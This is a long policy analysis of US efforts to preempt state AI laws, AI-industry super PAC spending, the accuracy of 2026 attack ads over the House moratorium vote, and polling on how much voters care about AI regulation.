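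One of the order's legal theories is that a state law can be unconstitutional if it regulates commerce between states. That argument may be hard to win because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers must raise pigs whose pork is sold in the state, even though nearly all of that pork came from elsewhere.

Early in 2026 the White House also directly pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He made opposition to AI super PACs part of his campaign for the state Senate and won his contest in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida had already said that an executive order could not stop his state from legislating.

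By the summer of 2026, the main proposals in Congress offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. On 4 June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) notes that the draft would also write existing AI programs into law.

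GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected state laws as those "related to AI development". That wording appears to cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act but seems less likely to cover rules on how an employer uses a screening program. If so, the draft bill would relieve the largest developers of duties they can afford and do little for a firm with ten employees.

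House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer groups also opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's three-year preemption is much shorter than ten years, and its audits are a real federal requirement, but opponents of preemption still considered it a bad trade.

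Senate negotiators went further. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working with Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also let the government block a model's release, subject to a challenge in federal court, and would override state AI laws. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. They had not published the text by mid-September.

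A power to block releases could slow an American developer far more than SB 53 or the RAISE Act does. In 2025 Cruz had defended a ban on state rules with no federal rules to replace them, but he was now negotiating over such a power. The moratorium's failure may have contributed to this change, because preemption now needed Democratic votes. Brad Carson of Public First Action offered another explanation in July, telling CNBC that concern about powerful new models such as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable had led to more bills and more discussion.

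| Proposal | State laws affected | Duration | Federal rules in their place | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI-specific laws | 10 years | None | The Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| Trump's executive order, December 2025 | Laws the administration considers too burdensome | No end date | None of its own | Cannot repeal state laws by itself |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development | 3 years | Audits of the largest developers twice a year | Not enacted |
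| Senate talks, September 2026 | Not settled in public | Not settled in public | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks, and a possible power to block models | Not enacted |

Bills that have not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them with Democrats in control. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard is possible.

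Some Democrats are open to a national standard. Ted Lieu told CNBC that there was bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing", but that many in his party had recently backed a children's online safety bill with a federal privacy standard as a floor. A floor lets states set stricter rules, so companies would still face different rules in different states. The industry wants a ceiling, which would stop states from going further. Agreeing to have a national standard would therefore leave the hardest part of the dispute, whether states can exceed it, unresolved.

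### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025, the month after the Senate removed the moratorium. It planned to spend $100 million supporting friendly candidates from both parties and opposing politicians it thought were holding the industry back. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would align itself with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who wanted light regulation.

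Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake helped allies in both parties and punished opponents, and Congress later passed a law the industry wanted. A candidate who saw what happened to one opponent might avoid the subject, so the money could influence races where the group spent nothing.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). CNBC also lists the investor Ron Conway, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defense technology company Palantir, as donors.

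The network announced much larger totals than its filings showed. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, while The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Leading the Future raised more than $50 million in that period. By April 2026 the whole network's announced total had passed $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million.

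Part of the difference may be money held by nonprofits, which have weaker disclosure rules than super PACs. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described the network at its launch as a mix of the two. Another part was probably unpaid pledges, as the Brockmans pledged $50 million and paid half of it.

The strategy seemed to work in the primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. This record is weak evidence of the money's influence, because a group can also achieve it by picking likely winners. The network's best-known success, the defeat of Alex Bores in New York, also gave him a larger audience. Bores said afterwards that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarized reporting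 by *The Intercept*.

By then the network's reputation had become a problem for its donors. At a tense meeting in May, OpenAI employees pressed the company to explain its links with Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI responded on 1 June that it did not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations". Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reports that some employees together gave more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC.

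Brockman told colleagues in June that he felt terrible about the distraction. In September about 100 Democratic campaign staffers asked party leaders to reject the network's money. *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign page by QuitGPT, the activists who had organized a boycott of ChatGPT, claims that more than 50 groups support a pledge to refuse the money. Support from Leading the Future could now hurt a candidate. In a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate an AI super PAC had supported. Guardrails Alliance, which was campaigning against the network, paid for the poll.

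The network responded by spending less, and mostly on races whose outcome was not in doubt. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and had $34 million left. *The Intercept* found that its only spending on competitive races was in support of Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Leading the Future had therefore done little or nothing by then to protect Van Orden, Ciscomani, Bresnahan and Barrett, who faced attacks for a vote it should have welcomed.

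Graham did not benefit much either. American Mission, the network's Republican arm, and Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centers, spent $4.8 million on her behalf. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four percentage points. The spending gave Andrews something to use against Graham, though the nickname alone does not explain the result in a year when Republicans lost so many seats.

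The network spent more than $24 million on primaries through June and about $10 million on the general election, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to CNBC and Stan. Its filings show little about which firms did the work. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that American Mission and the Democratic arm, Think Big, sent over 90 percent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence. The Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May that this hid the real recipients. Leading the Future says its practices are legal, and in late October the FEC had too few commissioners to act on the complaint.

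Stan names a newer committee, Innovation Council Action, among the other industry groups that want a national framework to override state laws. Some of the money has also moved into state politics. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) found super PACs there on both sides of the regulation debate. Spending in the states makes sense for an industry that could not get Congress to block state laws, because friendly state legislators can keep those laws from passing. OpenAI and other organizations are backing the American Infrastructure Alliance, which plans to work with local politicians on data center standards from 2027 to try to prevent local bans. Yildirim lists Pennsylvania among the states where the alliance hopes to succeed.

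## Whether the ads describe the vote fairly

The ads accused the four Republicans of blocking state laws that would protect children from AI chatbots. The bill they voted for would have stopped states from enforcing most such laws, but the moratorium never took effect. An ad could therefore accurately say that Bresnahan voted to block these laws, but not that he blocked them. Raw Story says the attack was about "blocking" state safety laws but does not quote the full sentence from any ad.

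### What the moratorium barred

The moratorium was part of section 43201 of the bill, which also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI and automation. For 10 years after the bill became law, no state or local government could have enforced a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. This applied to existing laws as well as new ones, which states could still have passed. *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), from the Transparency Coalition, which opposed the measure, reprints the full text.

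The moratorium defined AI systems and automated decision systems broadly. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that used AI, even in part. An automated decision system was any process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that influenced or replaced a human decision by producing a score, classification or recommendation. That could include a fairly simple formula for ranking loan applicants, which few people would call AI.

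The text exempted any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". It also exempted other laws under these conditions:

- The law's main purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI, help companies deploy it, or speed up procedures such as permits and zoning so that people could adopt it more easily.
- The law could not place substantive requirements on AI, such as rules on design, data handling, documentation or civil liability. Requirements under federal law were allowed, and so were those in a generally applicable law that treated AI the same as non-AI systems with comparable functions.
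- Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on costs, and the same for AI as for comparable systems.

The drafters joined these conditions with "and". Read literally, the text would have exempted an ordinary consumer-protection law only if its main purpose was also to promote AI, and almost no such law has that purpose. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* treated the conditions as alternatives, so that a law had to meet only one. *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, criticized the "double-negative nested exceptions to exceptions" in the committee's version but concluded that technology-neutral laws would probably survive. That reading is more sensible, because the exception for general laws would otherwise exempt almost nothing. But a company challenging a state's law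 in court could have argued for the literal reading.

Between the committee and the floor, House Republicans limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce", which probably protected states' rules on their own agencies' use of AI, and added the exemption for criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson said the changes followed talks with consumer-protection groups and were important for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The Senate version of 5 June dropped the criminal exemption, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), another group opposed to the moratorium, pointed out. The four representatives had voted for the House version, which included it.

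### A Pennsylvania bill on chatbots and children

In March 2026 the Pennsylvania Senate voted 49 to 1 for Senate Bill 1090, which would set age restrictions and other safeguards for AI chatbots. Its lead sponsor, Tracy Pennycuick, is a Republican, and BillTrack50, a legislative database, lists 11 more Republicans and six Democrats as sponsors. Operators of AI companions would have to tell users that the product may not be suitable for some minors. The state attorney general would enforce the law, with civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. According to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026), the state House passed a bill with a similar aim in September, over a senior Republican's objection that it was too invasive.

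Suppose Senate Bill 1090 were in force, and so was the moratorium as the House passed it. Pennsylvania's attorney general sues a company that never gave the warning, and the company replies that federal law bars the suit. A court would have to decide several things:

1. Does the state law regulate AI in interstate commerce? It does, because it places duties on companies whose chatbots people use across the country.
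2. Is its main purpose to help companies deploy AI? No, it restricts them.
3. Is it a generally applicable law that treats AI and comparable systems alike? No, its duties fall on operators of AI companions.
4. Does a violation carry a criminal penalty? No, the penalties are civil.

The company would very probably win. Supporters of the moratorium would have little reason to disagree, because its purpose was to block AI-specific rules. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a sympathetic account of the measure, describes its target as laws that single out AI.

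The moratorium would also have blocked other chatbot laws. Twelve states had enacted laws on companion chatbots by the middle of 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). On 28 October New York banned a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots that talk with children. The attorney general can enforce that law by suing for damages or to have a chatbot shut down, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Because these remedies are civil, the moratorium's criminal exemption would not have covered the law.

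The legislature in Ciscomani's state, Arizona, passed House Bill 2311, which set rules for conversational AI services and the minors who use them. Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, vetoed it in 2026. The moratorium would have made the bill unenforceable if Hobbs had signed it, but Ciscomani's vote is not the reason Arizona lacks this law.

A legislature could have tried to write around the moratorium by making violations of its AI law a crime, though prosecutors would then have had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. It could also have regulated every service that imitates friendship with a child, without mentioning AI, but it is unclear whether that would have worked. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Bullock (2025) gave the example of Tennessee's law protecting musicians' voices, which covers copies made by any technology, though legislators plainly passed it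 because of AI. Bullock wrote that nobody knew how a court would classify such a law.

### Protections that would have remained

Lawyers disagreed more about what states could still have done for children under the general laws that the moratorium's defenders cited. Frazier and Thierer said states would have kept their laws on deceptive practices, defective products and privacy, among other laws.

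In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. If Frazier and Thierer were right, the moratorium would have allowed those suits. A parent who heard in an ad that a representative had voted to block safety laws might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the moratorium would have left states no way to act against a chatbot company.

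Whether the suits would have succeeded is less certain. A general law had to treat AI the same way as non-AI systems with "comparable functions", and it is hard to say what the non-AI equivalent of a companion chatbot is. It might be a simple scripted program, a telephone helpline or a human pen pal. A contributor to Tech Policy Press' *Expert perspectives on 10-year moratorium on enforcement of US state AI laws* called the moratorium's reach "absolutely unclear", citing this wording.

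Lawsuits over product design raised a similar question. Reason Foundation's *Congress attempts to standardize AI rules, but legal challenges remain* discussed a case in which a federal appeals court let parents sue the company behind Snapchat over a design that allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Parents could bring the same kind of claim against a chatbot company. At a House hearing the day before the floor vote, members discussed a 14-year-old Florida boy who had killed himself after using a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge had already allowed a lawsuit over his death to proceed. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the hearing that "prevention is the cure". The moratorium would have blocked laws like Pennsylvania's, which is meant to change the product before a child dies, whereas a lawsuit can compensate the family afterward.

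The word "groomed" in the ads needs a similar qualification. It suggests sexual exploitation, and states could still have prosecuted people for crimes against children, including crimes committed with AI. But a state cannot prosecute a chatbot, and the new laws on how companies must design chatbots for children mostly rely on civil penalties.

Americans for Responsible Innovation rated more than a dozen state laws by how likely the House text was to block them. The Colorado, New York and California entries in the table below use those ratings, as published in *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025). The other entries come from applying the House text directly.

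| State law or bill | What it does | Probable effect of the House moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania Senate Bill 1090 | Sets safeguards for minors who use AI companions, with civil penalties | Blocked |
| Colorado AI Act | Makes developers and users of high-risk AI take care to prevent discrimination | Likely blocked |
| New York law on "addictive" feeds | Limits algorithmic social media feeds for children | Possibly blocked |
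| Michigan bills on sexual deepfakes | Create criminal penalties and a right for victims to sue | Prosecutions allowed, lawsuits at risk |
| General consumer-protection laws | Ban deceptive and unfair business practices | Not blocked, on the more sensible reading |
| California law on state agencies' use of AI | Sets rules for the state's own use | Unlikely to be blocked |

The later Senate compromise between Blackburn and Cruz is further evidence for the ads' main claim. It exempted state laws on children's online safety, which would have been unnecessary if the moratorium clearly hadn't applied to them. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that even this exemption would probably have failed to protect those laws because of its condition about burdens on AI.

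### One provision in a 1,038-page bill

The bill was 1,038 pages long, and the moratorium started on page 277. A representative who voted for the bill may have wanted its tax cuts and not cared about the AI provision, or disliked it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said in early June 2025 that she had not known about the provision and would have voted no if she had.

House members could not vote on the moratorium alone. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to have it removed, but the Rules Committee, which decides what amendments the House may consider, turned her down. The resolution setting the terms for debate treated the leadership's final text as already adopted. It allowed two hours of debate and one motion to send the whole bill back to committee, according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). All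 four representatives voted to take up that resolution, but members of the majority party nearly always support their leaders on procedure, so those votes are weak evidence of their views on AI.

However, the four would have found the dispute hard to miss. On 16 May, six days before the vote, the Associated Press's *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that the clause had surprised people who follow the industry and "outraged state governments". Legal Newsline's *Attorneys general oppose Congress attempt to limit state enforcement on AI regulations* lists the attorneys general of Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan among those who signed the joint letter against the clause that same day. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, is a Republican, so Bresnahan could not have dismissed the letter as a Democratic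 complaint.

None of the four sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which wrote the provision and held the hearing where members discussed chatbots and children. They may not have read the provision, which would explain their votes. But a representative is still responsible for a bill he votes for, especially when his own state's attorney general has publicly warned Congress about part of it.

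### What the one-vote margin implies

In the 215–214 vote, 215 Republicans voted yes, while two Republicans and all 212 Democrats who took part voted no, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025). The two Republicans were Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Warren Davidson of Ohio. Andy Harris of Maryland voted "present", and Andrew Garbarino of New York and David Schweikert of Arizona did not vote, according to The Western Journal's *House Passes 'Big Beautiful Bill' by Narrowest of Margins*.

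Any of the four could therefore have defeated the bill by voting no, but so could each of the other 211 Republicans who voted yes. A single switch from yes to "present" would also have defeated it, because a tied vote fails in the House.

The 215-to-214 margin made the bill look closer to defeat than it was. Garbarino and Schweikert supported it but missed the vote by accident. With their votes, the result would have been 217 to 214, and two Republicans would have had to switch to no to defeat the bill. If one of the four had threatened to vote no, Republican leaders would have pressed him to change his mind or offered him something for his vote.

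Each of the four had bargaining power before the vote. Leaders changed the bill in the final days to satisfy holdouts, and Florida Democrat Maxwell Frost complained during the debate that they had loosened the rules on gun silencers hours earlier to win somebody's vote. Republicans had already rewritten parts of the moratorium. Any of the four could have asked them to exempt children's safety laws or drop the provision, but none appears to have done so publicly.

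It is fair to say that each of the four voted to block state AI laws and helped the provision pass the House, but not that he voted for the bill to help AI companies. All four also voted for the final version, which did not include the moratorium, so they evidently wanted the bill with or without it.

Campaigns in both parties use votes on large bills this way. The House bill also contained a tax break for workers who earn tips, and a Republican could truthfully say that every House Democrat who voted on the bill voted against that tax break. Anyone who finds that attack misleading should object to the AI ads for the same reason.

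### The representatives' own positions on AI

None of the four Republicans appears to have commented on the moratorium before the House vote, or to have disowned it afterwards as Greene did. Their campaigns did not immediately reply to Politico about the ads, and Curi's article two weeks later includes no response from them. No fact-checking organization appears to have examined the ads.

Barrett argued with his Democratic opponent, William Lawrence, about data center construction, according to *Progressive William Lawrence unseats Tom Barrett in Michigan* (Green, 2026). That argument is not evidence of Barrett's view on preemption, because a candidate can support building data centers and also want states to regulate chatbots.

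The silence does not prove that the four supported the moratorium, but they had more than 16 months between the House vote and the first reports of the ads to call the provision a mistake. Doing so would have done them little harm once nearly every senator had voted to remove it, and it would have made the ads much less effective.

### Data centers, jobs and catastrophe

The ads have a stronger basis for linking the vote to chatbot laws than to data centers, lost jobs or "the end of the world."

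The moratorium did not approve any data center, so a voter who disliked one nearby could not attribute it to this vote. Nor did it clearly take away a town's power to refuse one. Most local rules on land, water and electricity apply to data centers whether or not they run AI, so they would probably have counted as general laws. But the definition of an AI system included hardware, and the drafters exempted state laws that streamlined zoning to help people adopt AI, which suggests they thought the ban could reach some zoning laws. A county that restricted only AI data centers might have faced a lawsuit.

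On jobs, the moratorium would have affected laws on how employers use AI to choose workers. Americans for Responsible Innovation rated an Illinois law against discriminatory AI hiring among those likely to be blocked. That law protects applicants from unfair treatment but does not stop an employer from replacing staff with software. If states had passed AI-specific limits on such replacement, the moratorium would have kept them from enforcing those limits for 10 years. An ad can fairly say that the vote would have removed a possible protection, but not that it caused anyone to lose a job.

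The bill's text gives some support to the tagline about "lining their pockets". The $500 million for modernizing federal computer systems would have gone partly to companies that sell AI, and relief from state rules would have saved the industry money. Viewers could take "their" to mean the four representatives, but neither fact shows that the representatives profited.

The vote would have removed one safeguard that states might adopt. The claim about the end of the world also assumes that the danger is real, that state laws could have prevented it, and that Congress would have done nothing for 10 years. Bullock thought a court would probably not treat California's SB 53 as generally applicable, so the moratorium would very likely have blocked it. But nobody knows how much that law's reporting and planning requirements lower the risk of a catastrophe.

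## Whether voters care about blocked state AI laws

Tomorrow Together used polling to choose the message of its ads. It hired Workbench Strategy, a research firm, to survey voters in the four districts, and Axios published some of the results five days before the election. According to Curi, voters there were more concerned about efforts to block state AI regulation than about data centers. They trusted Democrats more than Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by 7 to 10 points depending on the district. Majorities in all four districts said a candidate's position on AI mattered to their vote. Voters also broadly supported making data centers cover utility costs and holding AI companies liable for harm.

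Curi's article doesn't report the sample sizes, dates or question wording, or whether the firm reached people by phone or online. The sample size matters most for the party lead. Polls of a single House district often have about 400 respondents, which puts the margin of error on a lead at roughly nine points, so a 7-point lead in one district could be chance. Four polls that all show the same party ahead are much harder to explain as chance, because a combined 1,600 respondents would bring the margin on the average lead below five points.

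A larger sample does not correct a slanted question, though. Campaign pollsters often describe an opponent's vote in the words an ad would use and then ask how people feel about it. That is a sensible way to choose between two attacks, and Tomorrow Together had good reason to want an accurate answer before spending $4 million. But many respondents had probably never thought about state AI laws until a pollster raised the subject. Their answers would show how people react to the charge when nobody rebuts it, but would not show that they already cared about the issue.

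Tomorrow Together also chose which of Workbench's results to release, and it would have had no reason to give a reporter any that showed Democrats trailing. The finding that AI positions "matter" is weak on its own, since few people will tell a pollster that a serious subject makes no difference to them.

### Which party voters trust on AI

Two independent national polls from September 2026 found the parties nearly tied on whom the public trusts to handle AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42 percent of voters trusted Republicans more and 40 percent trusted Democrats more. Later that month, the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults. In that poll, 23 percent chose Democrats, 21 percent chose Republicans, and 39 percent said neither party could be trusted to do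 a good job, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

The two polls had nearly the same question, but 82 percent of people picked a party in the Times/Siena poll and only 44 percent did in the AP-NORC poll. The most likely reason is that AP-NORC's respondents could answer "neither", which was the most popular choice. Rothschild mentions no such answer in the Times/Siena poll, where many people who distrusted both parties presumably named the one they distrusted less. AP-NORC also interviewed adults in general, some of whom don't vote. A strategist could cite the Times/Siena poll to argue that voters had already split into two camps on AI, or the AP-NORC poll to argue that the issue was still open.

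Workbench's question was narrower than either. A voter who expects Republicans to do more for American technology companies could still expect Democrats to be tougher on the people who run them. Asking about "accountability" for executives favors the party voters see as less friendly to business.

The Democratic lead may also have had little to do with AI. In the Times/Siena poll, Democrats led by 7 points on the economy, 8 on the cost of living, 7 on immigration and 10 on the deficit. Republicans led only on AI. The Democratic leads cover the same range as Workbench's. Voters in the four districts may have preferred Democrats on most issues that autumn and expressed the same preference when asked about executives.

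NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported a 21-point Democratic advantage among battleground voters on AI data centers. Hart Research conducted the poll for Climate Power, another campaigning group. Democrats may have gained on the issue by election day, but this poll can't be compared with the September figures to measure a trend, because it was about data centers, which often draw local complaints about electricity bills and land.

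### The "80-20 issue"

Raw Story reports the group's finding that blocking state AI laws polled even worse than building data centers, but gives no percentage to support Ganapathy's "80-20" claim. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a separate poll in which 72 percent of people opposed an AI data center in their own community, so anything that polled worse would be very unpopular.

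Several groups have polled people directly about blocking state AI laws, usually because they opposed the idea. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, released a poll with the firm Echelon Insights on 29 May 2025, a week after the House vote. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported strong opposition to the 10-year moratorium across the political spectrum. In the same release, Common Sense Media called the measure a "reckless ban on AI safety laws" and urged the Senate to remove it. Echelon is a Republican firm, so a simple partisan slant is less likely.

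In December 2025, when Republican leaders were again trying to block state AI laws, the progressive group Demand Progress polled voters on whether Democratic leaders should fight the effort. *Voters Want Jeffries & Schumer to Fight AI Deregulation* (2025) found that 70 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of independents said yes. The release attributes the effort to Trump, Cruz and Scalise. If the poll question also named them, one would expect more Democrats than independents to say yes, but fewer did. So dislike of Trump probably doesn't explain the result.

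A third set of polls covered the districts of Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the two representatives behind the draft Great American AI Act. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported that wide majorities in both districts opposed weakening protections from catastrophic risk and watering down chatbot safety laws. The group released these results on 4 June, the day the two representatives published their draft. Hardly any respondents could have known what was in it, so they were judging the pollster's description. That wording probably increased opposition, since few people favor "weakening" a protection.

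Other polls asked more general questions about AI, and they show how much "80-20" depends on the answer choices. AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, an undated survey of toss-up House districts, had people choose between regulatory guardrails and no regulation. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, had them choose between safety and innovation. AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI development, as did Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The last column of the table excludes people who gave no opinion or some other answer.

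| Poll | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer | Split between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 81% want guardrails | 8% want no regulation | 91–9 |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 76% put safety first | 12% put innovation first | 86–14 |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% say AI is advancing too quickly | 21% say the pace is about right or too slow | 75–25 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% say AI is developing too quickly | About 33% say the pace is about right or too slow | 66–34 |

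Ganapathy's ratio is in the middle of this range. The two questions that offered a stark choice produced the most lopsided results. When people could say that AI was moving at about the right pace, a fifth to a quarter did. The choice between safety and innovation is also artificial, because most people want some of both. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll, where people rated each goal separately, promoting innovation was among the goals that Democrats and Republicans rated about equally.

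None of the four questions in the table mentions preemption. Someone who wants guardrails on AI could still prefer that Congress write them. A pollster working for the industry would probably ask whether the country should have one national standard or 50 different sets of rules, and many of the same voters might choose the national standard without contradicting themselves. That question would have been misleading for the May 2025 vote, since the moratorium included no national standard. It would be fairer for the bills Congress discussed in 2026.

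"80-20" is therefore a reasonable description of the demand for some kind of AI regulation. Polls also suggest that a large majority, including many Republicans, opposes blocking state AI laws, but these polls come mostly from opponents of blocking them and are too imprecise to support an exact ratio.

Many Republican voters agreed with that majority, even though Republicans in Congress did not. In the September online poll, 73 percent of Republicans put safety first, compared with 80 percent of Democrats. This disagreement helps Democrats only if some of those Republican voters care enough about AI to vote against their party.

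### Opinion and salience

Political scientists use the word salience for how much an issue affects a person's vote, whichever side the person takes. People can support a policy without giving it much weight when they vote. For example, polls have long found that more than 80 percent of Americans support background checks on all gun sales, but many of them vote for candidates who oppose such a law, because they care more about something else.

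Pollsters measure how much voters care about an issue in two main ways. They ask about a single issue and let people call it important, or they make people choose one issue from a list. The 2026 results for AI look contradictory because pollsters used different methods.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters called AI data centers a major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took this as evidence that data centers were a "top issue" for a majority. But in the same month Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote", according to Mills.

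Both can be true, because a voter may have five or six major factors but only one that matters most. The economy shows the same effect on a smaller scale. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that 84 percent of registered voters told the Pew Research Center in October that the economy was very important to their vote. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reported that about 4 in 10 voters on election day named it the most important issue facing the country. Having to pick one issue cut the economy's share by about half, but it cut AI's from a majority to almost nothing, even allowing for the difference between AI and data centers.

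The election-day figure comes from the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). About 3 in 10 voters chose the state of democracy as their main concern. That left roughly another 3 in 10 for all other issues combined, so AI was the main concern of a minority at most.

Another poll matched Cygnal's 1 percent. In May 2026, the progressive polling project Navigator Research asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts for "the most important issue that Congress should make a top priority". According to its *Navigating the Battlefield* (2026), 1 percent chose AI, 2 percent the conflict with Iran and 15 percent government corruption. Housing also got 1 percent, although voters do care what their homes cost. A question about the most important issue misses issues that bother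 many people but are few people's main concern.

Senior congressional staff guessed about the same. In Punchbowl News' April survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 percent put AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters, compared with 93 percent for inflation and the cost of living.

The AI industry's super PACs behaved as if they agreed. Koltai, who analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns, describes an ad from Leading the Future's Democratic arm that praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA". Another ad promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The industry had a reason to change the subject because its position was unpopular, but Public First, whose position was popular, also ran ads that never mentioned AI.

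One percent can still matter in a close district. If 1 percent of voters switch from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin moves by two points, and each of the four Republicans won by less than four points in 2024. However, many of the people who care most about AI were probably going to vote Democratic anyway. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats said AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

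The exit polls also don't clearly show that opposition to data centers benefited Democrats. CBS News says it did, because most voters who opposed having one nearby backed Democratic candidates. But big majorities of all voters opposed one, and in a strong Democratic year most members of almost any group that large will have voted Democratic. Most Republicans opposed one too, and they still predominantly voted Republican.

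Even good evidence about voters' views on data centers would not show much about their views on preemption. People can see a data center and may blame it for a higher electricity bill, but they can't see a blocked state law, and the moratorium never blocked one. Workbench's finding that voters were more concerned about blocking state laws is therefore surprising, and it would be easier to judge with the exact wording of the question. The most natural explanation is that the pollsters told people what such laws do, for example that they protect children from chatbots, and people reacted to that.

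The ads are partly an attempt to raise the salience of AI, so its low salience before the campaign is not an argument against them. A voter who learns that a representative voted to block child-safety laws may weigh AI more heavily or, even without any interest in AI, may take the vote as a sign of whose side the representative is on. Buchanan's poll gives some support to the second possibility. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters who had ranked AI last among their reasons still put AI companies and data centers with health insurers and drug companies.

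### Fear of catastrophe

David Shor, who leads the Democratic data firm Blue Rose Research, thought the ranking was changing. He told Politico in October that AI had "graduated from being this really niche issue" to one that ordinary people talk about, and he pointed to a spike in fears that it could cause catastrophic harm. He said the first politicians who could speak in a "sci-fi register" would "earn enormous dividends", though he is best known for telling Democrats to stick to popular, familiar subjects.

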